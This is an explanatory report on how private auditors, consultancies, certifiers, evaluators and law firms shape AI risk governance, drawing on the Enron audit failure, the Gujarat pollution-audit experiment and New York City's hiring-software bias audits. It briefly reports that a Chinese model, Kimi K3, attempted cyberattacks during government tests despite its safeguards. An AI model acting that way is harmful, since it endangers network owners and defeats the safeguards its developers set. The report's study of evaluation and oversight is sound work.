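# Private auditors, consultancies and law firms in the governance of AI risk

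## Who the private firms are and how their rules gain authority

Private governance of AI risk is the part of AI oversight done by organisations outside government. An accounting firm checks a company's hiring software for bias. An inspection company certifies that a medical device containing AI meets a European standard. A small nonprofit spends a few weeks testing whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. A law firm tells the model's developer what "reasonable" means in a new statute. None of these organisations makes law, but companies often learn their obligations from them first, and governments frequently learn what happens inside a company only from what these organisations write.

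Governments have long used private firms to check other companies. Shipping nations leave much of their hull inspection to private classification societies, and investors rely on accountants paid by the companies they audit. AI is unusual because governments start with so little expertise of their own. Most of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them, and much of what they know is a trade secret.

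### The firms and their work

The largest firms in this business are the Big Four, the accounting and consulting networks Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. They audit most of the world's big listed companies and also sell advice. Consultancies such as McKinsey and Accenture, which don't do financial audits, advise clients on how to set up a risk committee, what an AI policy should contain and which systems to worry about. Certifiers and inspection companies began in engineering and trade. *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, names Bureau Veritas and Intertek and notes that such firms already check compliance in fields from environmental standards to food safety.

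Specialist AI evaluators are newer and far smaller. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) can do. "Private" here therefore means outside government, not necessarily for profit. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and takes computing credits from the labs it works with. Law firms belong alongside AI auditors, though they rarely appear in lists of them. They read the statute closely before almost anyone else does, draft the contracts that pass its duties on to suppliers, and advise companies on which documents to write and which to keep confidential.

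All these firms do some mix of three jobs. They define risk by deciding which harms to check for. They write compliance norms by turning a vague legal duty into a procedure that a manager can follow. They also coordinate behaviour across organisations, because a firm tends to give all its clients much the same advice.

In a Canadian pilot, a public programme relied on private organisations for both the audit criteria and the audit. The government gave the Standards Council of Canada $8.6 million to develop AI standards and a way of checking conformity with them. The council then announced a project in which EY would audit the AI practices of ATB Financial, a lender in Alberta, against criteria from the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit. If other lenders had copied ATB, the institute's list of risks would have become the Canadian financial industry's list without any parliament voting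 on it.

A private rule has no legal force of its own, but it gains authority when somebody with power relies on it. A legislature may write the standard into a statute, or a regulator may accept a certificate in place of its own inspection. A large customer may refuse to buy without a certificate, and an insurer may require one as a condition of cover. A court may treat following common industry practice as evidence that a company was careful.

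### Audits, evaluations and certificates

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, finds that people use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. As a result, a law that calls for an "audit" can lead to very different work depending on who interprets it.

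In an audit, an outsider compares what a company does with stated criteria and reports the result. Whoever writes the criteria largely decides what counts as compliance. Assurance is the broader category of services, including audits, that give other people grounds to trust a claim. An evaluation is a technical test of what an AI model can or will do, such as a set of hacking tasks or an attempt to get the model to give instructions for making a pathogen. An evaluation might not cover the developer's procedures, which an audit might examine without testing the model.

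Certification is a private body's written statement that a company, product or process meets a standard. Certifiers are themselves usually vouched for through accreditation, which is formal recognition that they are competent and impartial. In Britain, a national body called UKAS accredits them. Under EU product law, member states also designate notified bodies, which are usually private organisations, to certify products.

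The most useful distinction among audits is between a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, which describes how it will find and manage severe risks from its models. In it, the developer promises to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, and to have two executives sign off on the result. A compliance auditor asks for the test log and the signatures, finds both, and reports that the company kept its promise. The company can pass this audit every year even if the test is weak. An adequacy assessor asks whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user.

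Bogen's list of goals for AI assessments also separates checking conformity with a defined requirement from investigating whether safeguards are adequate. The same confusion affects red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Looking for unforeseen harms requires a broad group of testers who are free to choose what they try, whereas testing a particular safeguard requires specialists and perhaps a protocol that defines failure in advance.

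Checking compliance costs much less than assessing adequacy. A compliance auditor needs records and a list of requirements. An adequacy assessment needs people who understand the model, deep access to it and a defensible view of how safe is safe enough, and there is no agreed standard of that kind for the gravest AI risks. Money and attention will probably drift towards compliance audits unless a law favours adequacy assessments.

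### What governments can see for themselves

How much private firms decide depends partly on state capacity, a government's ability to see, understand and act on what companies do. It has three components. Legal access is the right to demand documents, interviews and the model itself. Expertise means having staff who can interpret what they get, and computers to run tests. Power to enforce is the ability to fine a company, order a change or stop a release. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom each have a public body for advanced AI, and the three are weak in different components.

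The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. When the department announced the 2025 change, it described the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research, which is closer to liaison than supervision. The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements, which Hatheway counts with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

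The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at roughly $15 million by counting part of a government loan. It estimates that a bare-bones version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that doing everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, with 34 new AI posts in the wider programme, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. A NIST budget presentation (2026) gives the request as $28 million, up from $11 million. Either sum would only slightly exceed the estimated cost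 of the bare-bones version.

Leadership has also been a problem. The administration ousted the director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (Khanna, 2026). The head of NIST has filled in since.

The public also reportedly has less access to the centre's findings. Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator dated June 26, raised reports that the centre was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The halt was not immediate or total, since Khanna cites a joint American and British assessment from July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that attempted cyberattacks during the tests despite its safeguards. By November, however, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials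 had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already described a plan to move three senior officials there, citing the news site The Information. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence, which is possible but would not give outsiders more access to its results.

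An executive order of June 2026 set up a second federal scheme alongside the centre, a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models that cross a threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Because this work is secret, state legislators and private auditors cannot use any expertise it produces.

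The EU has legal powers over AI but is short of staff. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, dates the creation of the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to January 2024. The office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains; for most other AI systems, national authorities can demand documents, evaluate products and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* locates the office's powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers took effect in August 2026, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission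 Expands Staffing* reported.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff to use these powers, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the responsible commissioner gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament. Lawfare cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judges the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf. If the office stays small, private evaluators may well carry out some of its evaluations.

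In Britain the pattern is reversed. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI systems before their public release. If the American centre's $10 million is an eighth of the institute's budget, the institute has around $80 million a year. It works with developers but is not a regulator and cannot compel them to cooperate, so a developer that stopped would mainly risk embarrassment. It also has financial ties to the industry. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI for the institute's Alignment Project, a research programme. The money does not fund the tests of OpenAI's models, but it is still a gift from a company whose products the institute examines.

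Governments have, to a fair degree, chosen to have weak public capacity. Britain, a middle-sized country, decided to build a team that could test unreleased frontier models and had one within a few years, which undercuts the common claim that governments have to rely on private firms because no state could keep up with the technology. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of the government's budget. The American government knows about its shortage. FedScoop quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, telling a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

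More government hiring would help only to a degree. Hatheway reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on a typical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more. The institute also says that the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, weeks after its release. Hiring more staff would not by itself have given the agency access.

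Private firms can therefore provide a government with skill and labour, but not with the right to enter a developer's office or the power to stop a release, so an auditor without statutory backing sees only what the client agrees to show.

### Four theories of private authority

In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal add a third party to the usual picture of a regulator who makes rules and a target who must follow them. This regulatory intermediary interprets the rules, monitors the target or certifies compliance. Regulators bring in intermediaries because they lack technical skill, people on the ground, money or credibility with the industry. The regulator then learns about the target largely through the reports of the intermediary, which deals with the target directly and often. A company that wants a softer rule may therefore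 only need to win over the intermediary. Under this model, a regulator's control should weaken as its dependence grows. For example, an agency needs its own testers to recognise a careless evaluation and find another evaluator, and without them it has to take the evaluator's summary on trust.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli study who gets their way when private organisations set world standards for products and for accounting. These technical standards create winners and losers, because a firm whose existing practice becomes the standard has nothing to change, while its competitors must pay to adapt. One international body tends to dominate each field, so the contest over standards takes place inside that body. Büthe and Mattli argue that success depends on learning early what is on the agenda and presenting a united position, and that both depend on how well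 a country's own standard-setting system fits the international one. Their surveys of American and European firms support this argument. European firms had the advantage in product standards, because their national bodies feed into the international ones in an orderly way, while American standard-setters compete with each other. American firms had the advantage in accounting, where the United States had a single strong standard-setter.

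The prediction for AI is that standards will resemble what the early and well-organised participants already do. Governments seem to believe this. The American centre's page at NIST lists among its tasks ensuring US dominance of international standards for "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI). A civil society group with one volunteer on a standards committee is in a poor position by comparison.

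In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, examines the spread of audits through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. He is more interested in what auditing does to an organisation than in who writes the criteria. Auditors can seldom examine the work itself, because there is too much of it and it is too specialised, so they examine the controls over it, such as policies, sign-offs and records. Organisations respond by building controls that are easy to inspect, and having these controls eventually comes to count as good management. This can make an organisation easier to check without making it safer. Power also expects scandals to prompt calls for more auditing, but seldom serious doubt about whether the earlier audits worked.

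Power's argument is an interpretation, so it does not show that audited organisations are less safe than they would be without audits. Records are also useful, for example when investigating accidents. But his argument fits the distinction between compliance and adequacy well. A developer can document its release procedure perfectly while nobody outside the company knows whether its tests would catch a dangerous model.

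In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers and their advisers came to determine what American employment discrimination law means in practice. In rough outline, Congress banned discrimination without specifying what employers must do. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended visible structures such as written policies, complaint procedures and training, and employers copied one another until these were standard. Judges then took the structures as a sign that an employer had obeyed the law. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues read about a thousand federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

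Applied to AI, Edelman's theory predicts that a duty to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" measures will come to mean whatever frontier developers and their law firms are already doing when a judge or regulator first has to interpret it. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because the same process took decades and many lawsuits in employment law, and AI statutes have hardly any case law yet.

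The theories disagree about how much a stronger state would help. If Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal are right, it should help a lot, because private auditors will improve if the state hires testers who can check their work. Power's account gives less reason for hope, because a better-staffed regulator may simply ask for more records. Edelman's account emphasizes the wording of the law, since a precise statute leaves advisers less to interpret. But AI changes every few months, so precise rules quickly go out of date, which is the main reason legislators write vague ones.

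### The case for private governance and the case against it

People who favour private governance usually argue first that it is faster than legislation. An evaluator can write a new test within weeks of seeing a new ability in a model, while a statute takes years. This advantage is much smaller for private standards bodies, including those that write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when those standards and the arrangements for checking conformity were ready, as Lawfare explains.

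The argument from expertise is harder to dismiss. The private sector has the knowledge now, though governments might build their own later, and outside firms can pay salaries that a ministry cannot. Private firms can also work across borders. A regulator's authority stops at the border, but a Big Four firm can apply the same checklist in Toronto, Frankfurt and Singapore, and a developer would much rather face one set of questions than thirty. A private evaluator may also be freer to publish than a public one. METR publishes its findings, while the American government's own testers have stopped doing so.

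These firms have a weak mandate, however, because nobody elected them to decide how much risk from AI the public should bear. A consultancy that writes a template for its clients does not have to publish a draft, hear objections and defend the result in court, as an agency normally must when it writes a rule. People harmed by an AI system have no say in the template and may never learn that it exists.

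The other large objection is conflict of interest. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to find much, and a firm that also sells that company advice has another. Financial and pollution audits have shown that this danger is real and that payment rules can affect it. In AI, an evaluator who offends a developer can also lose access to its next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearing house to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Some bills in the US Congress would go further and have the government license private verifiers.

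The arguments for and against private governance address it in general, but the arrangements vary enormously. Bogen gauges an assessment's independence by asking whether the company controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the findings is disclosed. Adding one question about money and one about responsibility makes five, which apply to a bias audit of hiring software as well as to an inspection of a frontier developer.

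1. Who selects and pays the auditor? A company that can choose its auditor can usually also replace one who finds too much. A regulator could make the choice instead, or a common fund could pay the fee.

2. Who writes the criteria? They may come from a statute, a standards committee or the auditor's own methodology. They may also come from the company itself, as when an auditor checks a developer against the developer's own safety framework. In that last case a company can make the audit easier by promising less.

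3. What access does the auditor get? Typing prompts into a public chatbot is one thing, and seeing the model's inner workings, the training records and the staff who made the decisions is another. Hatheway notes that evaluators without a relationship with the labs often cannot get full access to models and training data.

4. Who sees the result? The full report might go to the public, to a regulator, to the company's board, or only to the lawyer who commissioned it. A one-page public summary can leave out whatever the company found embarrassing.

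5. Who answers for error? If an auditor passes a system that then does serious harm, someone might lose a licence, pay damages or face a disciplinary board, or nothing might happen at all. It is hard to hold an auditor to a standard that nobody has set. *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives* found that New York City's law on hiring software required an independent auditor without saying how to determine the auditor's qualifications, and that Canada's draft AI law, which parliament never passed, left them to later regulations.

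## What Enron and the Gujarat experiment show about paid auditors

People who propose audits of AI companies usually have the financial audit in mind. American listed companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and each company pays its own auditor. The collapse of Enron in 2001 showed how badly this arrangement can fail, but it took a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, to show how much of the problem comes from who pays.

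### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest American company by reported revenue before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

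Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that depended on Enron's own shares and, in several cases, were run by its chief financial officer. Andersen, its auditor, accepted accounts that left these partnerships out. It had also helped to design some of them. The Powers report, a 2002 investigation by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of partnerships. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts, removing nearly $600 million of the profit it had reported since 1997.

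Andersen had good access and competent staff, and some of them saw the danger. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They kept it, and an email about the meeting mentioned that fees might reach $100 million a year. A few weeks later Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

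Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents after regulators began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

It is hard to say how much the consulting mattered. A ban on it would have removed only about half of the money at stake, and the audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

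### What Sarbanes–Oxley changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars audit firms from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it. That committee, made up of directors independent of management, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, though the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

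The Act also created an overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before then, the profession wrote its own auditing standards and the big firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. It writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine auditors or bar them from the business.

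PCAOB inspections suggest that the problem shrank but did not go away. The PCAOB calls an audit deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence for it, which doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the Big Four, the figures were 26% and 20%. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Results improved again in the 2025 inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), including at the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

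A falling rate could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The PCAOB's reports don't name the companies whose audits failed, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp the inspections along with a new standard for firms' quality control.

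The PCAOB's legal position is weaker than it was in 2002. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down the rule that its members could be dismissed only for good cause, so the SEC can now remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it didn't belong in a budget bill. In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

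Under Sarbanes–Oxley, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. A committee of directors is better suited to hiring the auditor than a chief financial officer with something to hide, but the committee is part of the company being audited.

### The Gujarat experiment

We can't test whether an auditor paid by someone other than Enron would have acted differently. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that compared auditors paid by the factories they audited with auditors paid by someone else.

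Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to send the pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to require this kind of rotation after Enron, but Congress refused.

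Gujarat's auditors cheated. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were paid too little to have taken all the readings they reported.

The sample consisted of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

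- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
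- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of control plants near the end of the second year. The auditors of those plants hadn't been told that anyone might check their work, and the results didn't affect their pay.

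The most striking readings were for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently invented readings that would pass but still look real.

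Duflo and colleagues measured false passes across all pollutants by comparing the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant with the share that the back-checks found compliant. The gap was 29 percentage points under the old rules, and the new rules cut it by 23 points, or about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the change, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year, and these same firms reported more violations where the plant was not paying them.

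The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took samples at 408 plants from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

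The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

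The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges that did the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors had it run longer. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

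### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate have almost the same conflict of interest. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would weaken it in AI too, whatever they were testing.

Back-checks are much harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same chimney with the same equipment, then compare it with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Much AI risk has no such agreed measure. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and a second evaluator gets useful help out of it. The first might have been careless, or the second might have thought of a better prompt. A bonus for matching the second result would therefore penalise unlucky evaluators as well as dishonest ones.

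A second team could check some parts of an AI audit. It could confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised, reproduce a benchmark score or try to break into the servers that hold the model. But most of these checks belong in a compliance audit. If evaluators earned more for accuracy on checkable questions, they would have a reason to neglect the harder judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate.

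Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas AI has a few frontier developers and not many evaluators who can test their models. Random assignment is less effective when the pool is so small, and an evaluator can't learn a developer's systems in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in learning the client's business, which would also make sense for AI.

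Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants. In the year before the study, it cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the sample that submitted audits. No AI regulator has a comparable record, so a developer has less reason to change its behaviour after an honest but damaging report.

### How large the penalty must be

A simple model shows why paid auditors are hard to deter. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and expects to lose the client by reporting it. Let q be the chance that somebody catches a false pass, P the penalty if that happens, and V the expected value of future fees from the client. If the auditor cares only about money, honesty pays only when

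q × P > V.

Suppose the fee is $2 million a year and the client has an 80% chance of renewing each year. Ignoring interest, future fees are worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 2 × 0.8 / 0.2, so V is $8 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty must exceed 8 / 0.05, or $160 million. That is 80 years of fees, and a small evaluator would go bankrupt before paying it.

| Situation | Term that changes | Penalty needed |
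|---|---|---|
| Audit only, 5% chance of getting caught | Starting point | Over $160 million |
| Auditor also sells $2 million a year of consulting | V rises to $16 million | Over $320 million |
| Audit firm must leave after five years | V falls to $4.7 million in the first year and zero in the last | Over $94 million in the first year |
| Inspectors catch 20% of false passes | q rises to 20% | Over $40 million |
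| Outside body assigns and pays the auditor regardless of findings | V falls to about zero | Any real penalty |

Most of the Sarbanes–Oxley reforms change a term in this inequality. The consulting ban lowers V. So does a genuinely independent audit committee, because the auditor is less likely to lose the client over an unfavorable report. PCAOB inspections raise q, and its fines and bans raise P. Partner rotation doesn't change the firm's V, but it reduces what an individual partner stands to lose.

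In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment removed most of V, back-checks raised q, and accuracy pay added to P. The model may also explain why the old three-year limit on serving a plant had so little effect. An auditor that lost a plant to rotation could win another through its reputation for leniency, so V included fees from future clients as well as the present one.

The inequality leaves out the cost of doing the work. An auditor who makes up a reading saves the expense of taking it, so lying is more attractive than the table suggests. A fee that covers the cost removes an excuse for skipping the work, but an auditor whose work nobody checks could still skip it and keep the money.

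It also treats a firm as a single person, which Enron shows can be misleading. Andersen lost its entire business, worth about $9 billion a year in worldwide revenue. Hardly any regulator could impose a larger penalty, yet the risk of that loss didn't deter the people handling the Enron account. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. They also had the most to gain from keeping the client, while tens of thousands of colleagues shared the loss. Penalties on the individuals who sign a report may therefore deter misconduct more than a bigger fine on the firm.

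A product certifier paid by the manufacturer faces the same incentives. Insurance could change them, since an insurer that covers the damage has its own reason to want an accurate report.

### When governments should do the audit themselves

A government can also avoid the problem by using its own staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out when that makes sense. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

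For each regime, the paper identifies who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. It then scores the industry on "criticality", which combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. The scores are based on rough proxies. For example, the length of the relevant international standards helps to measure uncertainty, and the estimates of possible harm come from the British government's register of national risks.

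Public bodies do more of the auditing in highly critical industries that a few companies dominate. Government inspectors are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues conclude that a company should choose its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised. The need for many audits is a reason to use private firms, because a public body would struggle to do them all.

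For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, expose sensitive information or require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks through the same interface that customers use. The paper also accepts having government-appointed private experts carry out the critical tests, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's. When the government rather than the client selects auditors, they can win repeat business by doing good work instead of being lenient, so the prospect of future fees begins to favour honesty.

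The comparison describes how governments divide auditing now, but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The paper acknowledges this and assumes that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry. With only nine cases, much of its argument depends on that assumption. People lost their pensions at Enron, yet the comparison gives company accounts the lowest possible score for harm to outsiders because the British risk register doesn't list an accounting failure.

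Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, if the risks stay high and uncertain and a few developers continue to dominate. They based this partly on the staffing of existing regulators, scaled to a generative AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. The ratio of auditors to revenue in aviation implies 600 to 900 people, and the ratio in medical devices implies 100 to 200. The ratio in nuclear cybersecurity implies 1,250 to 2,000, but that estimate is extrapolated from only about 40 people.

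They also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much labour each kind of test takes. The resulting estimates suggest that expert red-teaming of a single new model would take 10 to 100 people a full month if the risks prove serious. Tests that probe the model's inner workings or give it extensive tools would need about as many people again.

The paper calls these figures a first, simplistic estimate. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits, since a developer can double its sales without training another model. The count for company accounts includes only two SEC employees who deal with the PCAOB and none of the hundreds who work for the PCAOB itself, so it greatly understates how many people it takes to supervise private auditors. Even the low end of the range for medical devices, 100 people, is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's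 safety unit.

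## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 made the standard test for bias in hiring software compulsory. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The test is a single division, which makes it seem easy to leave to private auditors, but most of the problems since then have been over who has to run it and on what data.

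### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs based in the city, including remote jobs attached to a New York office. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines such a tool as software built with machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that produces a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion in an employment decision. A program that ranks résumés is a typical example.

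An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

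The employer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. It also can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or qualification.

The law places no duties on vendors, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor that trained the model and holds much of the data. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the department relies on complaints to find violations.

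### Which tools count

The council didn't define "substantially assist", so the department had to, and it defined the term narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

Suppose two employers lease the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and each of two interviews 30%, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and a single interview 70%, so the law doesn't apply, and the employer doesn't have to have the scorer audited or notify applicants. A score that ties with another criterion also falls outside the definition. Few recruiters write such weights down, so an employer has a lot of freedom in describing how it decides.

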